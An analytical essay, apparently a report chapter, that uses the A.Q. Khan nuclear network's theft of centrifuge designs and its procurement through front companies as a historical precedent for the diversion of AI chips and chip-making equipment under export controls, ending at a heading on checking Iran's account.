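# The A.Q. Khan network as a precedent for the leakage of AI chips and chip-making technology

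## Centrifuges, AI chips and export controls

The A.Q. Khan network was a group of engineers, traders and firms that sold technology for enriching uranium, a key step towards nuclear weapons, to governments that could not buy it openly. Its organiser, Abdul Qadeer Khan, was a Pakistani metallurgist who copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He used those designs, and parts that his partners bought through front companies (firms that pose as the buyer to hide the real one), to build an enrichment plant for Pakistan. The network later sold designs, parts and machines to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and collapsed after its exposure in 2003.

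AI chips are processors for training and running AI models. Since 2022, the United States has restricted the export to China of these chips and the equipment for making them. Some chips have still reached barred buyers through intermediaries, the people and firms between the maker of a controlled good and its real user.

People compare the centrifuge and AI chip trades because in each, a few firms in a few allied countries make something that governments want to keep from certain states, and buyers obtain it through intermediaries who hide the end user. The Khan case is also over and has left a long record of court files and inspectors' reports, so it is a natural source of warnings about the ongoing chip trade.

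### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, and a uranium bomb depends on uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus readily splits and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to around 5 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for a weapon. The other bomb material, plutonium, is made in reactors. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, rank producing weapon-grade uranium or plutonium as the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon.

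A gas centrifuge separates the two kinds of uranium by their slight difference in mass, because they react in the same way and cannot be separated chemically. Operators feed a gas made from uranium into a hollow cylinder, the rotor, which spins very fast. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle, so the machine produces two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and the other slightly poorer.

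A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly and handles little gas, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade. Each stage of the cascade sends its enriched gas forward to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one. Adding stages in series raises the enrichment, while adding centrifuges in parallel raises the output.

The separative work unit, or SWU, measures how much enrichment a machine or a plant performs. It is not a unit of energy, although Wood and colleagues describe separative work as the effort that the centrifuge expends. The amount a job requires depends on the quantity of product and on the concentrations of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste, but not on the type of machine. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), by the physicist John Holdren, gives the example of a large power reactor, whose fuel requires about 146,000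 SWU a year. A modern commercial centrifuge delivers around 50 SWU a year, so some 2,900 of them could supply the reactor. Iran's oldest centrifuges deliver at most 1 SWU a year, so the same job would take at least 146,000 of them.

Holdren's arithmetic implies that enriching natural uranium to 5 percent, the grade for a power reactor, takes about 71 percent of the separative work needed for weapons material. The same machines can do the rest. Oelrich and Barzashka explain in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that a fuel plant and a weapons plant differ only in how the operator pipes the centrifuges together. A buyer of centrifuges can therefore always claim a peaceful purpose, and the claim may be true. The finished plant is also hard to spot, since Wood and colleagues estimate that it draws about as much power for its floor area as a food-service business. Purchases of parts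 are often easier to notice than the plant itself.

Some centrifuge parts reveal more about a buyer's purpose than others. Many workshops can make casings and pipes, and orders for them give a supplier little reason for suspicion. Rotors are much harder to make. A faster rotor separates much more uranium, but speed also strains the metal, and *The spread of nuclear know-how* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2004) says that keeping a rotor in one piece takes precision at the limits of modern engineering. Bearings were a problem for years, and American scientists failed to make centrifuges work for the wartime bomb programme because they had no reliable high-speed bearing. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, introduced one after the war.

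The rotor material has to be very strong for its weight, which narrows the choice to certain aluminium alloys, maraging steel (a very strong steel under export control) and, in newer machines, carbon fibre or fibreglass. In about 2009, Oelrich and Barzashka judged that the special metals and the precision machine tools for shaping them were still unusual enough for governments to watch the trade in them. R. Scott Kemp, who co-wrote the 2008 article, cast some doubt on this in 2014, when he argued that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without materials that export controls can reach. If he is right, only better centrifuges require the special metals, and a patient government could do without them.

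### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

More companies take part in making an AI chip. Nvidia, the American company whose chips do much of the world's AI work, designs chips but owns no factory to make them. Its engineers use software to lay out a circuit of billions of tiny switches, then hand over the design as a set of files. In early 2026, 31,000 of its roughly 42,000 employees worked in research and development, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*.

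Making a chip from the design files requires a chip factory, called a fab, and specialized equipment. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Other machines add films of material, etch parts of them away and check the result, and the wafer repeats this cycle for months. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines for the finest patterns, and American and Japanese firms are strong in most of the other types of equipment. This equipment has roughly the same role in the chip trade as rotor metals and precision tools have in the centrifuge trade, since someone with a design cannot make the chip without it.

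Most chip designers leave this work to a foundry, a company whose fabs make chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. A finished wafer holds many dies, each containing the circuit for one chip. The yield, or share of dies that work, depends heavily on how much practice the fab's staff have had with the process. Packaging then joins the die to memory chips on a shared base that carries signals between them. Nvidia buys the memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and pays contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron to assemble and test the final product.

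Few data centres buy individual chips. Nvidia typically delivers modules, subsystems or whole racks. NVIDIA's *Business*, the opening part of its annual filing, describes one such system, which links 72 AI chips with 36 general-purpose processors. Some of this hardware goes directly to cloud companies. The rest goes to server makers, distributors and system integrators, who sell it to their own customers, some of whom may also be resellers. The data centre then wires the servers together so that as many as hundreds of thousands of chips can work as one computer. A single chip is about as useless for training a leading AI model as a single centrifuge is for fuelling a reactor, though the chip can still run a small model.

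Chipmakers can see less of where their products go further down the supply chain. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in the same filing, estimates that 76 percent of the company's data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan in fiscal year 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. This indicates how far removed the customer Nvidia invoices can be from the final user. It does not prove that Nvidia lacks records of any given sale, since an estimate is enough for the accounts.

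### Five things that can leak

Diversion is the movement of a controlled good to a user or use that its licence or the law does not allow. Things other than goods can also leak, and they are harder to monitor. Libya received something of every kind, according to Jack Boureston's *Tracking the technology* in Nuclear Engineering International.

The most obvious items are finished machines, such as assembled centrifuges or AI chips in their servers. Officials can count them. Libya, for instance, declared 20 assembled centrifuges that had arrived in 1997. Investigators who get access to the machines can often trace them too. Servers carry serial numbers, and on some of Iran's centrifuge equipment inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium that pointed to a foreign origin. Chips are harder to copy than centrifuges. A good workshop can learn a lot by taking a centrifuge apart, but anyone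 who takes a chip apart still needs an advanced fab to make another.

Components, such as rotor tubes and bearings for centrifuges or dies and memory for AI chips, can also be counted, but each supplier can count only what it sold. Many components have legitimate uses, and they are hard to trace once they are built into a larger machine. A workshop with the right metal and tools may be able to copy a centrifuge part from a sample, but a die is no easier to copy than the finished chip.

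A leak of production equipment matters more, item for item, because one machine can make parts for years. But the equipment is large, expensive and easy to count, and few buyers could copy it. Whether anyone can trace it depends a good deal on how much maintenance it needs. An ordinary machine tool may run for a long time without help from its maker, while advanced chip-making equipment needs spare parts and visiting engineers, so its maker has a fair idea of where it is. Libya bought the equipment for an entire precision machine shop, and inspectors found it still in its boxes in January 2004.

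Counting doesn't work for written designs, because anyone can copy a drawing, an assembly manual, a chip layout or a fab's process recipe for next to nothing, and the owner still has the original and may never notice the loss. Copies can occasionally be traced, by luck. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found centrifuge blueprints that still bore the markings of Uranit. Uranit was the German partner in Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium whose designs Khan had copied.

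Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as the feel for balancing a rotor or raising a fab's yield. It moves with the people who have it. Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956, and the Americans persuaded him to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia. Iraq's secret centrifuge programme floundered until several German engineers helped. Such help does not always succeed. Libya also had a European expert but, by its own account, never got a centrifuge to work in that period. Nobody can count tacit knowledge, and it is slow to copy because every learner has to practise. Investigators have to trace it through people's contracts, travel and training courses.

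Export law covers part of this. Albright (2023), in *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology*, notes that control regimes treat technology as "technical data and technical assistance", which loosely correspond to its written and unwritten forms. He also finds that the annexes to the Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives international inspectors wider access to a country's nuclear work, include few nuclear technologies of either kind.

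### One order, and what each party can see

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular good to a particular buyer, usually for a stated use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on AI chips. Each state issues its own licences for nuclear goods, and the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agree common rules for doing so. A licence can bind people beyond the first sale. Nvidia warns its shareholders that the controls have limited how later users may use, resell, repair or transfer its products.

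In a hypothetical case, a reseller in a friendly country orders 100 AI servers from an American maker and says a local hosting company will use them. The servers need an export licence, so the maker asks for an end-user certificate, a document in which a buyer states who will use a good and for what. The hosting company signs one, the maker attaches it to the application, and BIS grants the licence. The reseller then hires a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport, which sends the crates through a port in a third country, a practice called transshipment. Most transshipment is ordinary, since ships do not sail between every pair of ports, but it can hide where goods are going. In this case, the crates go from the third country to a data centre in a state to which BIS would have refused the export, instead of to the hosting company.

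The maker has seen the order, the payment and the certificate, but not the second leg of the journey. The forwarder has seen shipping papers that list the sender, the receiver, the weight and a description of the goods, but it usually has no copy of the certificate to compare them with. The reseller may be the only party that has dealt with both ends, in which case it knows everything, or the hosting company may be a front that has fooled the reseller too. The user receives the servers and knows what they are for, but may never have seen the licence.

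BIS holds the maker's papers, and customs officers in the third country hold the forwarder's. Both sets can look in order, but someone could discover the deception by comparing them or by counting the servers at the hosting company.

All of this assumes that the good is on a control list. If the order had been for common vacuum pumps, which centrifuge plants and many other factories need, the maker might have shipped them without a licence. A catch-all control lets a state stop the export of an unlisted good that may serve a forbidden end use. It depends on someone suspecting that use, and the person best placed to do so is often a salesman who wants the sale. A government can also act on its own suspicion by telling a maker that a particular product now needs a licence. The US government did this to Nvidia in April 2025 for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay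 within the earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for the stock and purchase commitments it was left with.

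## How Pakistan built an enrichment plant from copied designs and bought parts, 1972 to 1987

Pakistan's leaders decided in about 1972 to develop nuclear weapons, and India's nuclear test in 1974 made the work urgent. They pursued both plutonium and enriched uranium at the same time. Nuclear Engineering International suggests that they may have come to favour uranium because the United States was pressing other countries not to help Pakistan extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Pakistan lacked the expertise and equipment for centrifuges. Khan brought the designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistani officials and European traders bought much of the rest, often openly.

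### What Khan saw in the Netherlands

Khan finished his doctorate in 1972 and joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that did research for UCN, the Dutch partner in Urenco. He was hired to study metals, and nobody expected him to handle vital secrets. The Ministry of Economic Affairs, which was responsible for the centrifuge project's security, therefore gave the post a low level of secrecy, according to Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), a report by the Dutch parliament's intelligence committee. As a result, the BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, made only a simple administrative check and found nothing against him.

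Khan's work went well beyond his job description. For two weeks in autumn 1974 he translated documents inside UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo. A veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that UCN was in a hurry to set up a German centrifuge called the G-2, so Khan saw a great deal of data on it.

Khan also took papers home from FDO. The radio programme VPRO Argos, in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), quoted a secret government report of July 1979 on how this happened. FDO needed English versions of some reports on manufacturing centrifuge parts, some of them classified as confidential. Khan volunteered his wife as translator and carried the reports home. FDO's head of personnel, who was also the laboratory's security inspector, later listed what the couple had translated.

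The evidence is clearer about what Khan saw than about what he took. The 1979 report concluded that he could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges, but only that he might have seen the drawings of the 4M, the most modern design of the time. Argos found a handwritten list of his assignments in the annexes. It includes translating 4M reports from 1975 and testing metals and pipe welds for the same machine. So he did work with 4M documents, though the list does not prove that he copied them.

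Parliament learned none of this at the time. The version of the report that ministers published in February 1980 left out the 4M, as the online archive Kernenergie in Nederland notes. In that version, the officials wrote that they could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data. The ministries did not release the fuller report until December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*.

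The centrifuges Pakistan later built are better evidence of what Khan took. Wood and colleagues trace Pakistan's first two mass-deployed types, the P-1 and the P-2, to early Urenco designs. The P-2 came from the G-2, but the origin of the P-1 is less clear. Frank Slijper's *Project Butter Factory* (2007) points to a Dutch design known as CNOR/SNOR, perhaps with some 4M elements, while international inspectors identified it in 2004 with the G-1, an older German machine. Slijper campaigns against the arms trade and judges Dutch officials harshly, but he draws on court records and declassified files.

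Khan also came to know the firms that supplied Urenco. Henk Slebos, a friend from his student days in Delft, was commercial director of Explosive Metal Working Holland, another UCN contractor, and visited Khan at FDO about welds for the 4M's pipes. Slebos's employer dismissed him in 1976 after UCN had complained three times that he turned up in places where he had no reason to be, and within months he was in Pakistan.

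### The warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, said that Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house. Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an inquiry by lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry, gives the most careful account of how Veerman responded. In 1975 he telephoned FDO's parent company without giving his name and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. Nothing happened, so he rang again. The lawyers could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor during a car journey, but only vaguely, because he knew that the supervisor and Khan got on well. He did not give the directors a specific account until September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, at which point a BVD officer was also in the room.

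Veerman, however, told the police in 1980 that he had informed his superiors while Khan still worked at FDO. The anonymous calls partly support his account, but they were easy to ignore because the caller gave no name and may not have named Khan.

In mid-1977 Khan wrote to Veerman from Pakistan asking for photographs of state secrets. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. He kept it, and later told the BVD that a director had asked him for it several times and had said it would be better to burn it. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded in 2020 that he had probably lost it because of his warnings.

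Officials had reasons besides Veerman's account to suspect Khan. A former security officer at Almelo told an interviewer that he had reported Khan to The Hague for asking questions outside his field, and that his superiors there had firmly told him to leave it alone. In October 1975 Khan's behaviour at Nuclex, a nuclear trade fair in Basel, raised more suspicion. FDO moved him to a different position. The BVD investigated him a second time but did not establish that he had obtained vital data. That December Khan went to Pakistan on leave and did not come back.

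Part of the trouble was that Economic Affairs was responsible for the project's security, and the BVD only for the quality of the vetting. Members of the Tweede Kamer committee complained that they could find no such sharp division in the decree governing the services. Even so, a quicker response to Veerman might not have stopped Khan. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about Veerman and sympathises with him, doubts that it would have, but thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have.

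### Lubbers and the CIA

Ruud Lubbers, who was minister of economic affairs in 1975 and prime minister in 1986, later gave another explanation. He told Dutch radio that the authorities held off acting against Khan in both years because the CIA wanted to learn more about his activities, as Expatica reported in *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). The New York Times had made a similar claim the previous December, but according to Stop Wapenhandel, the Dutch campaign against the arms trade, it dated the first request to the late 1970s, after Khan had left the Netherlands.

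Lubbers was well placed to know, but his claim was weaker than the headlines. According to Rediff (2005), the request to his ministry in 1975 came from the BVD, and he prefaced his account of American motives with "I think". He may have been repeating what the BVD told him, or guessing. He also had a personal stake, because the ministry he ran in 1975 was responsible for the project's security. In January 2006, a Labour member told the Tweede Kamer about conflicting press reports that Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and had taken its silence to mean he need not prosecute. Other members recalled that the justice minister knew of no source for any American influence. The US State Department declined to discuss "events long in the past", according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*.

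Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who followed Pakistan's programme from the mid-1980s, remembers the opposite. In his account, which Slijper quotes, the US government constantly raised both Slebos and Khan with the Dutch and grew frustrated when nothing happened. Both men could be right if some Americans wanted to watch Khan while others wanted the Dutch to act. Khan returned to the Netherlands several times, at least once with the approval of the head of the BVD, which would make sense if somebody preferred to watch him. But Lubbers is the only senior official to have made the claim under his own name, and nobody in these exchanges produced a document recording a request.

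### Buying from Urenco's suppliers

Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes Khan's organisation as a buying operation for Pakistan that only later began to sell. It started with people he knew. His old employer, FDO, was doing business with Pakistan by late 1975, and Khan arranged trips there for its sales manager in 1976, 1977 and 1979. By the manager's account, he consulted the BVD, the Dutch security service, before and after each trip and went with its permission, so the service was collecting information on the trade while it continued. In 1979 FDO received Pakistani orders for vacuum and measuring equipment worth 1.3 million guilders, about €600,000.

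Other firms already made similar goods for legitimate customers. Albright and Hinderstein name Leybold-Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment, as a major supplier to several secret nuclear weapons programmes, including Pakistan's, until it reformed in the early 1990s. Gotthard Lerch worked there in the 1970s, and investigators later suspected him of trying to obtain centrifuge parts for Libya.

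The buyers ordered parts and materials and split the work on them among separate firms. A Dutch company made steel tubes, a French one finished them, and other companies supplied pumps, lathes and electronics. Few of these suppliers would have recognized from their own orders that the buyers were building centrifuges.

Ordering parts also made it easier to avoid needing a licence. The Dutch government required licences only for goods on its list of strategic goods, a rule that a Ministry of Economic Affairs note confirmed as late as April 1985. Anyone who knew the list could look for an unlisted item that would do the job. Slebos remembered supplying everything from electronics to construction materials, "all kinds of things that were not forbidden to deal in".

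Pakistan's government sent purchasing agents to its embassies, and its diplomats placed some of the orders. An office called the Special Works Organisation did much of the buying in the Netherlands. At first the buyers had little need to disguise their purchases. But the Khan affair became public in 1979, and from April of that year the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs largely blocked legal purchases. Slijper infers that middlemen such as Slebos then became more important, and the later purchases support this.

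A 1981 sale by Philips, the Dutch electronics company, illustrates the change. Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders to OPAK Intertrade, a Swiss company that was little more than a postal address. Slebos had set it up through a tax adviser in Zurich. OPAK sold the equipment on to PAK Chemical in Islamabad, a cover for Khan's project, and made a profit of 450,000 guilders that year. Philips also paid Slebos a 76,000-guilder commission. In August the tax adviser created another shell company, in London, which became the destination on paper for later shipments.

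### Steel tubes from a transmission maker

The largest known Dutch sale of centrifuge material began less than a year after Khan left the Netherlands. Between November 1976 and September 1979, Van Doorne Transmissie, a Tilburg firm that was trying to develop a new car transmission, exported 6,200 tubes of maraging steel to Pakistan. The order came through the Pakistani embassy in Bonn, and the firm had no export licence, according to *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague to Washington.

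Slijper reports that Van Doorne's management was convinced that the tubes would go into centrifuges. The firm's manager told the press in 1980 that the tubes were very common and available anywhere, and that the firm had worked quite openly. But a spokesman for Economic Affairs said that the firm had kept exporting after the government warned it, orally and in writing, to stop, so its openness does not prove that it was innocent.

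The government had also known for a long time. In April 1977, about six months into the deliveries, Slebos's former employer Nico Zondag told a UCN security officer and officials from the ministry and the BVD that Slebos had brought him a metal tube to treat, said it was for ultracentrifuges and shown him what looked like drawings from the project. The BVD saw no point in investigating Slebos further. Slebos took the work to Calorstat, a French firm that was also a UCN subcontractor, and two UCN employees came across the tubes there by chance in February 1979. That June the BVD received information that the user was in Pakistan.

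Even so, a discrepancy in the paperwork ended the trade. In September 1979 customs officers at Schiphol airport held 300 more tubes because the shipping document did not match the contents of the cases.

An official at Economic Affairs admitted to the embassy that steel tubing did not generally need a licence, but he thought traders should recognise a possible nuclear use and apply for one anyway. In 1984 the court found no proof that Van Doorne had developed the tubes specifically for centrifuges, and the firm escaped conviction. The court considered what the tubes were designed for, regardless of how a buyer might use them, although the buyer was what made the sale suspicious. A senior foreign ministry official complained in a secret memo that the prosecutor had passed up a further appeal, apparently on purpose.

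The first remedy was closer customs scrutiny of goods with both civilian and military uses. The control list changed more slowly. In October 1985 Slebos applied to export 10,000 steel balls, which he described as bicycle balls and which matched those in UCN's own centrifuges. Early in 1986 the ministry proposed adding such balls to the list, noting that they were essential to centrifuges. This provisional measure should have taken effect at once, but the next revision of the rules left the balls out, for reasons Slijper could not discover. The European Union did not have a common catch-all control until 1995.

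### An oscilloscope for Rawalpindi

The law did cover some of what Pakistan wanted. In 1983 Slebos ordered an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays fast electrical signals, from the Dutch branch of the American company Tektronix. His customer, General Aziz of Pakistan's government procurement office, expected trouble over a licence and suggested sending the instrument through a company in Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates. Slebos sent the accessories straight to Rawalpindi with a separate shipper. Customs officers intercepted the oscilloscope at Schiphol that October. The official account is that they found it by accident, but Slijper thinks it equally likely that they were watching Slebos.

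A court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison in 1985. A year later, an appeal court replaced that with a six-month suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders. The judges agreed that he had deliberately tried to export the instrument without a licence, after an official warning. But his clean record counted in his favour, as did the lack of proof that the instrument was for the nuclear programme. The fine was about a quarter of the commission Philips had paid him in 1981.

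Officials did find ways to obstruct Slebos without changing the list. They told companies not to deal with him, and several obeyed. When he ordered a Japanese lathe for the Punjab Fertilizer Company in Rawalpindi, the ministry refused him a licence for the financial side of the deal, partly because it believed the company was buying for the nuclear programme. Slebos's lawyer told the court that the same company had since bought two identical lathes directly from Japan without difficulty. Slebos lost the case in October 1986, but if his lawyer was right about the lathes, the refusal had deprived Slebos of his profit and delayed Pakistan by only a few months.

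### What the sellers knew

Slebos was complicit by his own admission. He testified that Khan had asked him early in 1977 to supply goods to a laboratory that would enrich fuel for a reactor in Karachi, and that he had done so regularly ever since. This was a poor cover story, because the Karachi reactor ran on natural uranium, which is not enriched. He also told the court that an official had warned him in 1980, that he knew his goods might be needed to enrich uranium, and that he carried on because he was short of money. Van Doorne's managers were also complicit if Slijper is right about what they believed, though no court convicted the firm. FDO knew its customer very well, but it could argue in its defence that the BVD did too.

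Wilful ignorance is harder to prove, because a firm that avoids asking questions leaves little evidence in its files. Philips sold to a Swiss postal address and paid commission to a Dutch trader, which should have made its staff curious. There is no evidence that they knew who was behind PAK Chemical, and by 1984 the company would not sell Slebos an oscilloscope without the ministry's approval. Leybold-Heraeus supplied so many secret programmes that it is hard to believe nobody there wondered about the customers, but Albright and Hinderstein do not say what its managers knew about any particular order.

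Some sellers probably were deceived. The Dutch agent for the Japanese lathes had an end-user statement from a fertiliser company, but licensing officials later told the agent that the company was not the end user. Tektronix's Dutch branch had an order from a Dutch engineer, and nothing in Slijper's account suggests that the branch knew about the general or Sharjah. Calorstat's case is less clear. As a UCN subcontractor it might have recognised the work, but its staff talked freely about the order to visitors from UCN, which suggests that they had nothing to hide.

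A few people refused to help. Zondag turned Slebos down and reported him. In 1981 and 1982, Slebos tried to buy steel parts that appeared to be for a bomb itself. An Austrian steelmaker declined, and Dutch investigators warned off two other firms. A Turkish associate of Slebos delivered some of the parts anyway, according to the newspaper NRC Handelsblad.

Another trader, a Dutch company director named Van Belle, became suspicious about an order from Slebos for several hundred kilograms of depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment. He went to the Israeli embassy in Brussels. The authorities stopped the cargo ten days after he met an Israeli agent. They then arrested Van Belle, and he was the only person to stand trial. A trader who heard about his case might well have concluded that it was safer to ignore any suspicions about an order.

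### The case against Khan

Britain and West Germany had a direct interest in the affair as partners in Urenco. Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that she had raised it with the Dutch prime minister on 6 December 1979 and had received an assurance that his government was doing everything possible to prevent a repetition (Hansard, 1979). The Dutch justice authorities announced a criminal inquiry into Khan in February 1981. They did not issue an arrest warrant, reasoning that they could not have him extradited anyway.

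On 14 November 1983 a court in Amsterdam tried Khan in his absence, convicted him of attempted espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. In 1985 an appeal court overturned the conviction because the summons had gone to the wrong address. Prosecutors could have sent a new one, but they dropped the case. The case against FDO also failed, and nobody in the Dutch cases of the early 1980s went to prison.

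It is probably too late to find out why, because the criminal file had disappeared by 2005. Lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry could trace only the verdict and the minutes of the hearing. State archive inspectors thought it likely that the court had destroyed the file under the ordinary rules, though they could not rule out that somebody had borrowed it and not returned it. Dawn reported that Anita Leeser, the judge who had sentenced Khan, told Dutch television that courts "just don't lose things like that" and that she suspected the CIA. The inspectors' explanation needs fewer assumptions, although it is odd that the rules would let a court destroy the file of a man who was by then selling centrifuges.

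### From drawings to weapons-grade uranium

By 1976 Khan was working at a new enrichment laboratory in Pakistan. He later claimed that his team first enriched uranium in April 1978, a little over two years after he left the Netherlands, and reached weapons grade in early 1983. Khan liked to advertise his achievements, so these dates may be too early. By the mid-1980s American officials believed that the plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, was enriching uranium beyond the level used for reactor fuel. By either account, Pakistan took between seven and ten years to get from the theft to weapons-grade uranium.

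The plant was small by commercial standards. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western intelligence agencies estimated before 1992 that Pakistan could perform 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year. That is a tenth or less of what Holdren's large power reactor would need for its fuel, but enough to make material for several bombs.

Khan had given his engineers designs that they knew worked, so they could skip years of failed prototypes. But making and balancing rotors took tacit knowledge that was not in the drawings. The engineers also had to learn to produce the uranium gas, connect the centrifuges in cascades and keep them running together.

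This seems to have been difficult. Slebos said that "problems came up" when he first flew to Pakistan in late 1976, and that his experience as a metallurgist and naval troubleshooter was useful. Khan's 1977 letter to Veerman shows that Khan still wanted information from Dutch colleagues a year and a half after leaving the Netherlands. By the mid-1980s the purchases included lathes and special machines from Switzerland, which suggests that Pakistan was making more of its own parts. How much the theft mattered depends partly on whether Pakistan's engineers could have managed without the stolen designs.

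### What Washington wanted more

The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of the enrichment programme. Eight months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The CIA began supplying the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, and Slijper adds that Washington also valued the country as a counterweight to revolutionary Iran and China. In 1981 Congress waived the sanctions and approved $3.2 billion in aid over six years, although the enrichment work had not stopped.

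A 1985 US law made further aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. This condition was much easier to meet than the old one. Pakistan could now enrich uranium and buy equipment to do so without losing the aid, as long as the president could certify that it did not have a finished bomb.

American officials did press European governments about the purchases, and Slijper notes that the Dutch often moved against Slebos only after a foreign intelligence service had prompted them. But a Dutch minister who saw Washington paying Pakistan billions had little reason to put much political effort into stopping Slebos, a trader in Alkmaar. Lubbers said he had found it a bit strange that Khan could carry on, and had thought, "okay, it's American business".

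In July 1987 US agents arrested a Pakistani-born Canadian in Philadelphia, and prosecutors accused him of trying to buy maraging steel for Pakistan's programme. President Reagan signed that year's certification in December.

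## How the network sold to Iran and North Korea, 1986 to 2002

By 1987 Khan's partners were selling as well as buying. Pakistan had a working enrichment plant and was making more of its own parts, so the European traders who had supplied it probably expected fewer orders. Albright and Hinderstein write that Khan and his associates slowly expanded their import business into exports, to make a profit and find more work for their foreign collaborators. A new customer would need much the same goods as Pakistan, and the traders already knew who made them.

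Pakistan also had P-1 centrifuges to spare once it could build the P-2, whose maraging steel rotor is stronger than the P-1's aluminium one and can spin faster. An old P-1 was still valuable to a government with no centrifuges. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the 500 P-1s that went to Iran in the mid-1990s were either machines that Pakistan had retired or ones that the network had ordered from contractors. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported traces of highly enriched uranium on Iran's imported parts. The traces suggest that at least some of the parts had come out of a working plant.

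Drawings were even better to sell, because Khan could sell the same set to any number of buyers. Trevor Edwards, a British inspector, had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s, when Khan was in the Netherlands. When Edwards saw Iran's centrifuges, he recognised the machines he had known nearly thirty years earlier, according to *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), a Carnegie Council talk by the journalist Gordon Corera.

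Khan probably had motives besides money. Albright and Hinderstein mention pan-Islamism and his contempt for Western controls on nuclear technology. In the late 1980s he published articles in technical journals that hinted he was willing to share sensitive information, which may also have served as advertising. Pan-Islamism might help explain the sales to Iran and Libya, but it can't explain the one to North Korea.

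### The 1987 offer to Iran

Iran turned to the network after failing to buy what it wanted openly. Before the 1979 revolution it had signed nuclear contracts worth around $10 billion with Western companies, which never completed them. In the mid-1980s it tried without success to get firms in Argentina, France, Germany and Spain to finish its power reactor at Bushehr. Iran told inspectors that it then decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007). On 28 February 1987 the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) wrote to the prime minister about the plan, asking for complete confidentiality. The prime minister endorsed the plan five days later.

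Iran and the network had been meeting since 1986. *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (Lewis 2005) repeats a Washington Post account of a 1987 meeting in Dubai, where Mohamed Farouq, a Sri Lankan businessman, and Heinz Mebus, a German, met three Iranian officials. Only one handwritten page of the network's offer survives. It lists a disassembled sample centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, a workshop, and equipment for turning uranium gas back into metal and casting it.

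Iran says the network delivered very little of this, only drawings, specifications and some components of two disassembled centrifuges. Iran bought a number of the other items on the page directly from other suppliers, according to the IAEA's November 2005 report. So the list was useful even for things Iran did not buy from the network, because its officials now knew what to look for elsewhere.

The papers also included 15 pages on making uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape used in bomb cores. Iran says it never asked for those pages. By 2007, the IAEA had seen no sign that Iran had cast uranium this way, and was still asking Pakistan about the document.

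The network may have hoped to keep dealing with Iran after the 1987 deal. In March 2005 the American ambassador to the IAEA cited press reports that the intermediary had meant the deal as the first of many "phases", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*. But Iran says it had no further contact with the network until 1993.

*Khan's Story*, a press report reposted on Iranian.com, quotes Khan's later account. He wrote that General Beg, the army chief, had made a commitment to Iran and pressed Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto to honour it. According to Khan, her military aide then asked him to pack up components of two discarded P-1s and two sets of drawings, which an intermediary passed on. The two machines match Iran's description, but Bhutto only took office in December 1988, after the date Iran gave. Khan may have been describing a different delivery,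 or he may have misdated an earlier one so that he could blame other people for it. Beg denied bartering nuclear weapons for cash, and said he had told an Iranian delegation in 1988 to talk to Bhutto.

### Checking Iran's account

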